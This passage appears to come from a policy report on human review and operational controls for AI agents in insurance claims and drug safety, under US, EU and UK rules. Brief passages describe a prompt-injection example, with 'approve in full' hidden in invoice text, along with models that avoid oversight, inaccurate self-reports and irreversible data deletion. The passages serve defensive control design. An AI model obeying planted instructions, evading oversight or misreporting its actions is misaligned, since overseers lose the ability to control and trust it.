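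This is much stricter than asking for a human in the loop, and a supervisor can check parts of it easily. Licences, the number of denials and the hours each clinician worked are all on record. A doctor who signs 400 denials in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is very little time to consider a medical history. The quality of the doctor's thinking is harder to check, and an inspector would need to see which records the doctor opened.

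Arizona tries to deal with that problem in its own law, which took effect in July 2026. A medical director must review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. But an insurer that breaks this rule will rarely leave proof, because a director who agrees with the software 400 times may have judged each case independently or may have read only the recommendation.

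These laws have large gaps. They let insurers automate approvals, which makes sense for the patient, but they also do not cover refusals for other reasons, such as a policy that excludes the treatment. Many large employers pay for their staff's care themselves, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Federal law also governs coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have helped the patients in the UnitedHealth case. Medicare separately requires a suitably qualified clinician to review such a denial before the plan issues it.

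#### The threat of federal override

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway while Congress had stalled. State insurance laws have some extra protection under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which prevents a federal statute from displacing them unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. If Congress banned state AI rules in general terms, insurers and states would probably go to court over whether the ban applied to laws like SB 1120.

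### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. For private insurance, the list in Annex III covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individual people in life and health insurance. It does not mention claims, or home and car insurance. The list therefore includes an agent that decides whether someone can buy life cover but not one that refuses a claim on that cover, although the refusal could cause a larger loss.

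A table in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes a customer-service agent as high-risk once a company integrates it into insurance decisions. The Act's wording is narrower, and its high-risk category for insurance covers only decisions about risk or price in life or health insurance. The paper correctly notes that the Act does not define an agent. Classification depends on what the system is for, so an insurer cannot avoid the rules by calling its agent an assistant.

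#### When the duties start

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems.

The omnibus also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the start date. This test works well for a pricing formula that stays the same for years, but it is much harder to apply to an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months. It would also give an insurer that wanted to stay outside the rules a reason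 to put off improvements.

#### What the reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that builds it) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give recommendations. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

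Article 26 covers the deployer, the company that uses the system, which is usually the insurer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer that builds its own underwriting agent has both sets of duties.

Together these come close to the conditions for effective review, but neither article mentions an important one, the time a reviewer has. A supervisor could argue that an underwriter with 30 seconds per application lacks the necessary "support", but the insurer could reply that it had provided training, a stop button and formal authority, as the Act requires.

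### Whether every action needs a record

Nannini and colleagues argue for a demanding reading of Article 14. They say oversight must be effective during use, because reviewing an agent's work afterwards is too late if the agent has already sent an email or a payment. They also argue that the controls must sit outside the model. Instructions in the agent's prompt are not enough, because training may have rewarded the model for avoiding oversight. A company therefore needs infrastructure to send each proposed action to the right level of oversight and to record who was notified, what that person decided, and why. Without records of individual actions, they say, a provider can't show that anyone exercised the oversight it designed.

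The last step is persuasive as a point about evidence, since an insurer could show a supervisor an excellent approval screen and the supervisor would still not know whether underwriters read it. But the argument goes further than the text of the law. Article 14 is mainly a duty to design a system that people can oversee. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint capable overseers, so a provider that sells an agent to an insurer may never see the insurer's approvals.

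Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers must generally keep those logs for at least six months. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but Article 12 does not mention a reviewer's reasons. It requires logs for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, to identify the people who verified the results, but has no such requirement for insurance.

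Nannini and colleagues also concede that the Act doesn't require approval before every decision. A person need not intervene if an action's remaining risk is acceptable without approval. Because reviewers' attention is limited, this is more workable than requiring approval for everything. But it leaves much to the provider's own risk assessment, and a supervisor would have to examine that assessment before it could say that an approval was missing.

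One proposal would keep approvals from blocking an agent's other work by holding only the steps that depend on the action under review. In a health insurance application, the agent could keep gathering documents while an underwriter considered whether it had understood a diagnosis, but it could not calculate a price from that diagnosis. Once the underwriter decided, the system would reassess the waiting steps before carrying them out.

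A full set of records would let a supervisor compare how long each approval took with the length of the file and pick cases to reopen, although it would not prove that anyone had thought about the decisions. Such records are therefore worth requiring for refusals and other serious decisions, even if Article 14 does not require them.

European standards bodies are drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that may settle how much detail a log needs. International guidance on oversight is also in draft, but Nannini and colleagues note that it assumes a system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer, whereas agents working together may pass results to each other before a person sees any of them. They describe the Act's essential requirements as already binding, but the omnibus has made that out of date for insurers. No court will test their reading of Article 14 against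 a life insurer's agent before December 2027.

### European rules for other insurance AI

EIOPA's August 2025 Opinion on AI governance and risk management covers most of what the high-risk list leaves out, including claims and home insurance. It is addressed to national supervisors and explains how existing insurance law applies to AI. Insurers should assess the risk of each use and adopt proportionate controls on areas such as fairness, record-keeping, explanations and human oversight. The board remains responsible, and staff who oversee a system need suitable training.

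This gives a supervisor grounds to question a claims agent now, without waiting until December 2027. But "proportionate" leaves a lot of room for disagreement. An insurer might treat refusals of small claims as low-risk because each involves a few hundred euros, while a supervisor might consider the total across 50,000 of them. EIOPA plans to wait about two years before reviewing how national supervisors apply the opinion, so differences between countries could last a while.

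Since January 2025, insurers have also had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets rules for technology risk and for contracts with technology suppliers. Nannini and colleagues note that a company supplying an agent for claims processing may fall within those contract rules. An insurer could use such a contract to obtain the logs and test results that its reviewers need.

### Personal responsibility in Britain

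Britain has no insurance rule that specifically requires a person to review an AI agent's decisions. The FCA relies on general duties instead. Insurers must handle claims promptly and fairly, must not reject them unreasonably, and must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. These duties apply in the same way whether a person or an AI agent refuses a claim.

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime is distinctive because it makes named executives answer for parts of a firm. When the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, regulators can act against that executive if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. For example, if handlers have 20 seconds to check each refusal, and the head of claims knows this and changes nothing, responsibility can fall on the person who set the workload, not just the handler whose name is on the letter. This partly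 answers Green's concern about blame and the related worry, which Nannini and colleagues take from the legal scholar Fink, that an overseer becomes a "liability sponge".

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main supplier properly. The case did not involve AI, but an insurance executive who accepted a supplier's word that its AI agent was ready could face similar questions.

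In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer rules apply to AI and how much assurance it expects from senior managers. That October the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in *AI in financial services* (2026). It drew them from its supervisory work, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's support. The examples are not binding, but a manager who ignored a published warning would find it harder to argue that he or she had taken reasonable steps.

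In January 2026 the FCA launched the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, into how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The review was set up to advise the FCA's board on the longer term, so a claims director designing an approval step now has to work from the existing duties.

### An agent that only recommends

Suppose a health insurer's agent recommends refusing 1,000 requests in a year, and staff follow its advice in 990 of them. The insurer says the agent makes no decisions. The rules treat this claim quite differently:

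| Rule | How it treats the agent | What it expects of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC draft supplement | Counts it together with fully automated systems | No set standard; the insurer reports whether there is a human in the loop |
| California's SB 1120 | Allows the advice but not a denial by software | A competent clinician considers the patient's records and decides |
| EU AI Act | High-risk if it assesses risk or price, but not if it handles claims | Can understand, question and override the output |
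| EU data protection law | May treat the advice as the decision | Real influence over the result |
| UK data protection law | Treats the decision as automated if human involvement is not meaningful | Meaningful involvement |

#### Removing the recommendation

Under the NAIC draft, which includes a question about a human in the loop, a system can count as having a direct impact on consumers even when a person makes the decision. The draft includes both "automation", defined as working without human intervention, and "augmentation", defined as suggesting an answer or advising a person who decides. It excludes "support", which covers systems that provide information without suggesting a decision. Industry had asked for definitions of the three terms in December 2025.

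An insurer could easily report an agent that gives advice as one that only provides support. It could delete "recommend refusal" from the end of a summary and leave five paragraphs that mention only reasons to refuse. The handler would learn just as little about the case for paying, and examiners would have to read some of the summaries to notice.

The AI Act has a similar exception, with a better safeguard. A system in Annex III is not high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's health. An agent that assesses applicants for life insurance would almost certainly profile them.

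#### When advice becomes the decision

The most direct rule comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to banks. The bank made the final decision on each loan, but it almost always refused applicants with low scores. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid the law by having one company produce the score and another refuse the loan.

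The same reasoning seems to apply to an insurer that runs its own agent, even though no second company is involved. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities already treat a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it. Nannini and colleagues also report that Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that a company that deploys an agent remains responsible for how the agent processes personal data.

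Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

The 990 refusals could be lawful even if they were found to be automated. The GDPR allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the customer's explicit consent, with stricter limits for health data. The insurer must then usually let customers obtain human intervention, explain their side and contest the result. For small, simple claims, this may well be better than having someone approve each decision without reviewing it, because the customer knows that nobody has looked at the case yet and can ask someone to do so.

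#### Who is really deciding

The 99% agreement rate is a reason to investigate, but like any override rate it cannot separate a good agent from careless reviewers.

A supervisor could measure how much the agent's advice matters by having the insurer retest 200 old files in which the agent recommended refusal. Two groups of handlers would decide the same files, one with the recommendation and the other with only the original documents. If the first group refuses 198 requests and the second refuses 170, the advice accounts for about 28 refusals. That would not show which group was right, but it would be strong evidence that the agent in effect decides some requests. If both groups refused about the same number, the insurer could fairly say that its staff would have reached the same overall result without the advice. None of these rules requires an insurer to run such a test.

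## Oversight rules for medicines

Under GxP rules, a medicines company must show that a computer system works before relying on it for regulated work, much as it would for a machine in a factory. The company writes down what the system is for, tests it against that description and releases it only if it passes. Every later change goes through change control, in which someone assesses the change, decides what to retest and approves the result. The system must keep records that reveal tampering, and a named person is responsible for how the company uses the system.

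In the US, many of the record-keeping requirements come from 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's 1997 rules on electronic records and signatures. A system must keep a time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted each record, and new entries may not hide old ones. Each electronic signature must belong to one person, and the signed record must show what the signature means, such as review or approval. An agent therefore cannot sign as the reviewer. But a signature, like any logged approval, cannot show whether the signer read the record.

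### Scripted tests and agents

Companies traditionally validate software with scripted tests. A script might tell a tester to enter a side effect dated before the patient took the drug and confirm that the safety database rejects it. One pass is good evidence that the database will keep rejecting such entries, because conventional software should treat the same entry the same way each time.

An AI agent given the same side-effect report twice might check the drug's label first on one run and search the literature first on the next, then reach a different verdict. If it chose among four tools at each of six steps, it could take 4,096 routes, and a test script with a fixed route would cover only one. The script would also fail a run that reached the right answer by another sound method. Burugupalli and colleagues point out that traditional validation still assumes predefined scripts and predictable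 outputs. Part 11 reflects a similar assumption, since it calls for checks that enforce the permitted order of steps where appropriate.

Test scripts remain useful for checking the limits around an agent. A tester can instruct the agent to delete a report and confirm that the database blocks the deletion. The database does this through ordinary access permissions, so the result should not vary between runs.

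The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, finalised in September 2025, lets a company match its testing to the risk and use unscripted tests, in which someone who knows the work explores the software and looks for faults. The company records who tested the software, what they found and why they accepted the result. Unscripted tests suit an agent better than scripted ones because the tester can follow up anything odd. However, they don't give an error rate, so the company would also need to run the agent on a large set of cases with known answers. The FDA wrote the guidance for makers of medical devices, but drug companies can borrow the method. The guidance sets no separate requirements for agents.

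### Which models Annex 22 allows

The EU's rules on computer systems in drug manufacturing are in Annex 11 of its good manufacturing practice guide. Regulators last made substantive changes to the annex in 2011, without machine learning in mind, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. They are now revising it and drafting a new annex on AI together with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates.

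PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* is strictest about critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it allows only models that are static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (identical inputs always give identical outputs), and it rules out generative AI and large language models. This also excludes any agent built on a language model, though the draft doesn't mention agents.

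A deterministic model could still classify the same cracked vial as sound every time, but a consistent error is easier for testers to reproduce and fix.

The draft allows language models in less critical work if qualified staff are responsible for making sure the outputs suit the intended use. If a company tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, it must describe that person's responsibility in the statement of intended use, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Someone may have to check every output, depending on the risk and on how well the company has tested the model.

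This is more demanding than most insurance rules, because the company must keep evidence of how well the reviewer performs. Drug makers already know how to produce such evidence. Under EU rules for sterile medicines, people who inspect vials by eye must requalify at least once a year on samples with known defects, under conditions that take account of fatigue. A company could similarly test the people who review an AI system by planting errors among the system's outputs.

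The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company has to measure how well its staff do the job today. Few companies that buy an agent to save time will already have measured this.

#### When every output looks reasonable

Even a consistent reviewer can miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to classify deviations, or departures from manufacturing procedure, by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that one site's deviations had always been classified as medium or low risk.

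The tool had been trained on a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It looked for words such as "sterile" and scored events lower when it didn't find them, including some that should have been high risk. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on.

Bhandari advises companies on compliance and gives no figures, so the case can't establish how common such errors are. But it illustrates why the draft requires separate testing of subgroups, such as sites, and regular checks that incoming data still resemble the data the company tested. An insurer whose claims agent was trained mostly on city flats could make the same mistake with farms.

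#### Whether the ban will last

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026. The public consultation from July to October 2025 drew about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) at first expected a final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, put publication in early 2027.

The ban on generative AI is the part most likely to change. Brendan Cuddy of the EMA told Bioprocess Online (2026) that the comments favoured judging AI by its use and risk rather than its technology. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July about whether guardrails (automatic limits on what a model can do or output) could make generative AI acceptable. It asked experts how much human review companies would still need, and whether some critical decisions would be unsafe no matter what guardrails and oversight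 were in place.

*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) argues that lifting the ban would make little difference, because language models could not meet the draft's other requirements. Nobody outside the supplier knows what text a model learned from, so a company can't prove that its test cases weren't in that text. The model's explanations come after the fact, and its probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true.

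The first objection looks too pessimistic. The draft lets companies collect their test data after training, so a company could test a fixed version of a language model on deviation reports written after the model's release. The other two objections are harder to answer. A company could measure how often the model's high-confidence answers are right, but would have to do so separately for each use.

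### Trials, submissions and drug safety

Annex 22 covers only manufacturing. Four other texts matter more for agents that help run trials, prepare evidence or monitor side effects. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), agreed with the FDA, lists ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage of a drug's life. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* explains how a company can show that an AI result is credible enough to support a regulatory decision. The other two are E6(R3), the trial standard from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), and a report on AI in drug safety from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-governmental body.

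| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it expects of people |
|---|---|---|
| EMA and FDA principles | Published in January 2026; not binding | Combine expertise in the AI and in its use; assess people and AI together |
| FDA credibility guidance | Draft from January 2025; the FDA still called it a draft in June 2026 | Define the question and the risk, plan the tests, and judge whether the results are good enough |
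| ICH E6(R3) | In effect in the EU since July 2025; the FDA published it that September | Sponsors answer for their systems and contractors; doctors answer for medical decisions |
| CIOMS report | Published in 2025; not binding | Match human oversight to the risk of the task |

None of the four includes separate requirements for agents. The FDA named AI agents in its warning letter to Purolea, but it applied a rule that makes a company's quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. That rule does not mention AI, so existing duties can cover an agent that no rule names. The letter requires an authorised person to clear everything an agent produces, which is practical for a few dozen procedures but much less so for hundreds of outputs a day.

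The eighth joint principle may be the most useful for human oversight. It calls for companies to assess "the complete system including human-AI interactions". Following it properly means testing the agent and its reviewers together before release. But the principle is one sentence long and sets no method or pass mark, so an inspector would struggle to fault a company for a poor assessment.

#### The FDA's credibility guidance

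The FDA's draft has seven steps (Faegre Drinker, 2025). They start by defining the question the company wants to answer and the model's context of use, and end by judging whether the model is adequate for that use. The amount of proof required depends on the model's risk, which is based on how much its output counts relative to other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. Where a person works with the model, the evaluation should cover how the two perform together.

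A company might cite its human reviewer as a reason to test the AI less, as it might under the NAIC's bulletin. Under the rules for medicines, that would be justified only if the reviewer looked at evidence other than the AI's output.

The draft also excludes uses that only make a company more efficient, such as writing a submission, if they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. This could exclude many of the agents that companies describe in public. A site-selection agent is harder to classify, because a poor choice of sites can leave a trial too small to give a reliable answer.

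It is unclear when the FDA will finish the guidance. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in June. The agency's drug centre has added AI to the topics on which it plans guidance this year, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. But Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the FDA's AI strategy uncertain. Under an executive order, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (FDA, 2026), so the final guidance may have a different name, but the new term does not change what a company has to prove.

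#### Trials and side effects

ICH E6(R3) requires sponsors to validate computer systems in proportion to the risk they pose to trial participants and to the reliability of the results. It also makes sponsors responsible for choosing investigators with adequate resources. If an agent ranks a hospital without considering its current capacity and the sponsor picks that hospital, the sponsor cannot pass responsibility for the choice to the agent or its supplier.

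More detailed European guidance is in preparation. According to the EMA's June minutes, a mature draft of an annex on computer systems in clinical trials was expected by late 2026. Guidance on AI in clinical development should follow in 2027 (EMA, 2026).

For drug safety, the CIOMS report is the most specific of the four texts, and EMA (2026) lists it among the past year's key initiatives. The EMA is preparing its own guidance as a set of questions and answers, which it can extend as new cases arise. It plans to consult on the guidance in spring 2027. It asked regulators and companies what the guidance should cover, and human oversight ranked first in the early results. Until the guidance is ready, a company that wants an agent to handle side-effect reports has to work out most of the details from general rules.

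### An agent that sorts side-effect reports

Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports of suspected side effects a year, of which 2,000 are serious, for example because the patient died or went to hospital. US and EU rules give companies 15 days to send many serious reports to regulators. The company's AI agent reads each emailed report and its attachments, checks the drug's label, and puts the report in an urgent or a routine queue. It cannot close, merge or delete reports.

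#### What the company must show before release

The company first writes the context of use, which covers the products and languages the agent handles, the sources it may consult, and who reads each queue. Next, it measures how well staff sort reports now. If they recognise 97% of serious reports, the agent should also reach 97%. This follows the principle in Annex 22 that a new system should do no worse than the old process, which makes sense here even though Annex 22 doesn't apply to drug safety.

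Experts then label a set of past reports that nobody used to build the agent. If the agent recognises all of 99 serious reports, the company can be 95% confident that it recognises at least 97% of serious reports overall. If it misses one, the company needs 157 serious reports for the same confidence. These are minimum sizes. An agent that recognised 99% of serious reports would pass the 157-report test only about half the time, so a company that didn't want to reject good agents by chance would need a larger set. It would also need enough reports in each important subgroup. Testing five languages separately would take at least 495 serious reports.

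Testers should run each report through the agent several times. If the agent marks a heart attack report as urgent in four runs out of five, it will probably pass a test with one run, but in real use the report has a one in five chance of ending up in the wrong queue. Testers should also confirm that the agent opened the attachments, because a report can look harmless when the only sign that the case is serious is in an attached hospital letter.

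Finally, the company tests its staff by planting copies of serious reports in the routine queue and measuring how many they find and how quickly. It uses copies so that the test cannot delay a real case.

#### What a person must check

Suppose the agent passes. It recognises 97% of serious reports and wrongly marks 10% of the others as urgent:

| | Urgent queue | Routine queue |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reports | 1,940 | 60 |
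| Other reports | 800 | 7,200 |

All 60 missed reports are in the routine queue, so experts who check only the urgent queue would find none of them. A random 10% sample of the routine queue would contain about six and leave about 54 undiscovered.

The safer design lets the agent decide only the order in which people read the reports. If someone reads every report within a few days, a sorting mistake causes a short delay instead of a missed deadline. A company that receives 10,000 reports a year would have 40 to read each working day, which would take just under seven hours at ten minutes each. One person could barely manage this, so the company would need at least two to allow for holidays and difficult cases.

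A company with 500,000 reports would need about 50 readers and would be tempted to rely on samples. It could at least add a conventional rule that sends any report mentioning a death or a hospital stay to a person, whatever the agent decides.

The reader should work from the original report, not the agent's summary. They should check whether the event is serious, which drug the patient took and when the company first received the report, since the deadline depends on that date. Someone else should compare the queues each month by product, country and language, because a fault that affects one group of reports may not be visible in any single report, as in Bhandari's example.

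#### When the supplier updates the model

When a supplier replaces the underlying model, the company is no longer using the agent it tested. If the new version recognises 95% of serious reports instead of 97%, another 40 a year will go to the routine queue, and no individual report will look unusual.

Under the change control rules in the draft of Annex 22, a company would document any change to a model, assess whether to retest it and fully justify any decision not to. It would also need a way to detect unauthorised changes. In practice, the company should fix the version of the model it uses and require notice of updates by contract. When an update comes, it should run the old and new versions on the same reports and have experts examine every case where the results differ.

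Some of those reports should be new. If staff adjust the agent's instructions after each failed test and reuse the same reports, the agent may improve only on those reports. The draft therefore requires companies to record how often they have used their test data. The company should also retest its reviewers if the new version writes differently, because a more fluent summary might make them less careful.

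The company needs enough trained staff to sort reports by hand if the supplier withdraws the old version before the new one passes. It can't leave the decision to the supplier. According to ISPE, the regulator leading the work on Annexes 11 and 22 thinks vendors can help a company but cannot replace its own knowledge and accountability. How a company can track changes inside a supplier's cloud service is less settled, and the EMA asked about it at its summer workshop.

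### Proof in advance and responsibility afterwards

Medicines rules mainly require proof before a system is used, while insurance rules mostly hold the firm responsible for how it treats customers. Proof in advance can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, and it makes a company measure the work that the software will replace. But the proof covers only the version and use that the company tested. Because it takes time to prepare, a company may keep a weaker model that it has already validated, or produce an impressive file and then monitor the system too little once it is in use. Insurance duties don't need rewriting when the technology changes, but they often take effect only after the harm, and only if a customer complains or an examiner opens the right file. An agent that changes every few months is difficult for both approaches, because the proof soon goes out of date and a new fault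 can affect thousands of claims before anyone connects the complaints. Of the medicines rules, insurers could most usefully copy the retest after each change, which costs relatively little once a firm has a good set of test cases.

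## Limits, logs and stop controls in operation

Test cases show how an agent performed on the day of the test. Once the agent is handling real claims, the insurer also needs controls to limit the damage from a mistake, find out what happened and correct it. Most of these controls are older than AI. Companies have long restricted which staff can open a customer's file or release a payment. An agent needs similar limits because it can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices.

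### How much control an agent needs

Imsirovic gave the NAIC regulators five factors for judging how tightly an insurer should govern a system: the importance of the decision, the system's autonomy, whether the insurer can explain the results, how quickly the system can change, and how far the insurer depends on a supplier. An agent that summarises a burst-pipe claim for an adjuster has little autonomy, but the summary still matters because the adjuster relies on it. If the agent can also pay the claim and runs on a supplier's model that the insurer cannot test independently, it needs much stronger controls.

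Imsirovic offered the factors for discussion, not as part of AM Best's rating criteria, and gave them no weights or cut-offs. They leave out volume, and reversibility is not a separate factor, though Imsirovic includes it among the controls. The NAIC's draft supplement includes a question about how insurers assess reversibility.

### Minimal permissions

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the data and tools its task requires. The agent that checks cover can read the policy but cannot edit it, and the one that estimates repairs cannot see bank details. This limits the damage from ordinary mistakes and from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. A dishonest contractor could put "approve in full" in white text on an invoice. An agent without access to the payment system could not carry out that instruction itself, though it could still pass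 a misleading result to an agent that has access.

Like Nannini and colleagues, IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to instructions in a prompt. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and no more authority than the person it acts for. The drug company MSD uses agents to help produce trial protocols. By default, it allows agents built into suppliers' software to work only within that software.

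A permitted action can still be wrong. An agent with permission to pay claims can pay the wrong one, and steps that are each permitted can together cause a leak, as in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because staff soon notice when an agent lacks access it needs but have little reason to notice access it no longer uses.

Firms can test permissions directly. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at the Singapore property company CDL, using seven accounts with different access rights. Testers asked indirect questions to draw out information that an account holder should not see, then compared the answers with those authorised users received. An insurer could use the same method to check whether a home claims handler can get an agent to reveal a customer's medical history.

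### Approval that depends on the action

Looking up a policy changes nothing, so it needs no approval. Changing cover affects what the customer can claim later, and issuing a payment moves money that the insurer may not get back. Both need approval, and each approval should apply to one exact action. If a handler approves AUD 8,000 for a named plumber and the agent then changes the account number, the payment system should require a new approval.

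Standing approvals weaken the protection that permission prompts provide. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, requires new permission to edit files in each session, but a user can permanently approve a type of command for a project. Tencent therefore added a check that requires fresh approval when an already approved command looks suspicious. The user's protection then depends on how well that check detects dangerous commands.

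A gate also needs a rule for when nobody responds. IMDA recommends denying the action by default. For a claim, this should mean the agent waits, not that the insurer refuses the customer. A long wait can do harm, so the request should pass to a second handler after a set time.

### Limits on spending and volume

In November 2026 the FCA set out what it expects of firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Its main concern is agents that go beyond giving information to move money or arrange borrowing at speed and scale, according to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

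As well as an approval threshold for single payments, an insurer needs limits on the total an agent can pay per claim and per day. With only a threshold of AUD 5,000, an agent could pay for an AUD 12,000 repair without approval by splitting it into three invoices of AUD 4,000. An agent that can pay up to AUD 500 per claim without approval and handles 800 claims a day could pay out AUD 400,000 before anyone checked the total. A daily limit of AUD 100,000 would reduce that maximum by three quarters.

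Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses a similar limit for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorised limits. The ceiling alone would not catch a swap of two employees' salaries, because the total would stay the same. Insurance payments are also less predictable than payroll, since a storm can multiply honest claims overnight. A fixed daily limit would delay payments when customers most need them, so a manager should be able to raise it after checking a sample of claims.

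Spending limits protect the insurer's money but not a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses, because an agent that refused every claim would never reach its limit. Insurers therefore also need an alert for unusual numbers of refusals.

### Execution records

The execution record for the burst-pipe claim should include the agent's steps and the exact versions of the policy and the model, so that staff can find other claims with the same fault. IMDA recommends that no one be able to delete failure logs. It also recommends focusing monitoring on high-risk actions, because full logs are too long to follow closely.

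The Replit case showed that an agent's own account of its actions is not enough, so confirmation that a payment was made should come from the bank. A log also has no record of a document the agent never looked for. Ordinary software can catch that omission by comparing the documents the agent opened with a list of those the claim requires.

An agent's logged reasons need particular caution because they don't fully explain why it acted. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

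### Stop switches and rollback

A stop switch for a claims agent should withdraw the agent's access, hold queued payments, and pause other agents that rely on its results. The switch only helps once somebody has noticed a problem. A faulty agent that makes 100 wrong payments an hour, averaging AUD 300 each, would cost the insurer AUD 240,000 if nobody noticed for eight hours. If staff then took ten minutes to stop it, the insurer would lose another AUD 5,000.

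Stopping an agent can also leave work half finished. If the bank has sent a payment but the file still lists the claim as unpaid, someone may pay the claim again after the restart. A unique reference for each payment lets the payment system reject the duplicate.

When an insurer shuts down an agent, people need to take over its work. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, told the NAIC meeting that insurers should plan for shutting down an agent as they would for the loss of a key employee. A manager may hesitate to shut an agent down if staff have lost the skill to handle claims by hand.

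Rollback means returning the system to an earlier safe state. Restoring the whole claims database to yesterday's copy would erase the agent's errors, but also every correct change that staff and customers have made since then. Reversing only the agent's changes is usually better, but it requires a log of the old and new values. Payments and letters are harder to undo. An insurer can release small payments every few hours instead of immediately, which leaves more time to catch mistakes.

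An agent may do damage that staff cannot undo. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, gave the example of an agent that irreversibly deletes an insurer's claims data to free storage space. He contrasted this with a chatbot that misleads a customer, a mistake staff can correct. The insurer should therefore keep backups that the agent has no permission to change.

### When the supplier changes the model

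An insurer can retest after an update only if it knows about the update, and Imsirovic told the NAIC that contract terms on notice and testing can be much harder to obtain than other controls. An insurer without those terms could rerun a set of claims with known answers every week to look for unannounced changes. With 50 claims, it would catch only large changes, because a fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% would mean only one more wrong answer.

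Insurers can also change the risk without changing the model. Imsirovic cited AISI tests of simulated cyberattacks in which models performed 59% better with ten times the computing budget and no retraining. A claims agent might likewise behave differently if the insurer gave it more time, another tool or wider permissions.

IMDA therefore lists changes to tools and business conditions among the triggers for a review. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt. But adding "be strict about poor maintenance" to a prompt could change the outcome of thousands of burst-pipe claims, so even small edits need a quick test on known cases.

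Many insurers may depend on the same model, in which case one bad update could affect them all. Imsirovic pointed out that each insurer may see only its own dependency. A regulator that collected reports of supplier failures could spot the pattern sooner.

### A graduated scheme for AI-written code

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes a way to decide how much oversight each piece of an agent's work needs. The scheme covers agents that write software for regulated firms, not decisions on individual claims, but one changed line in an insurer's payment software could affect thousands of claims.

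The scheme classifies each coding task by four properties: whether it affects a function for which a regulator expects human oversight, how directly it affects customers, whether the firm can reverse it without harming them, and how sensitive the data are. Fixed rules then assign one of three levels of oversight:

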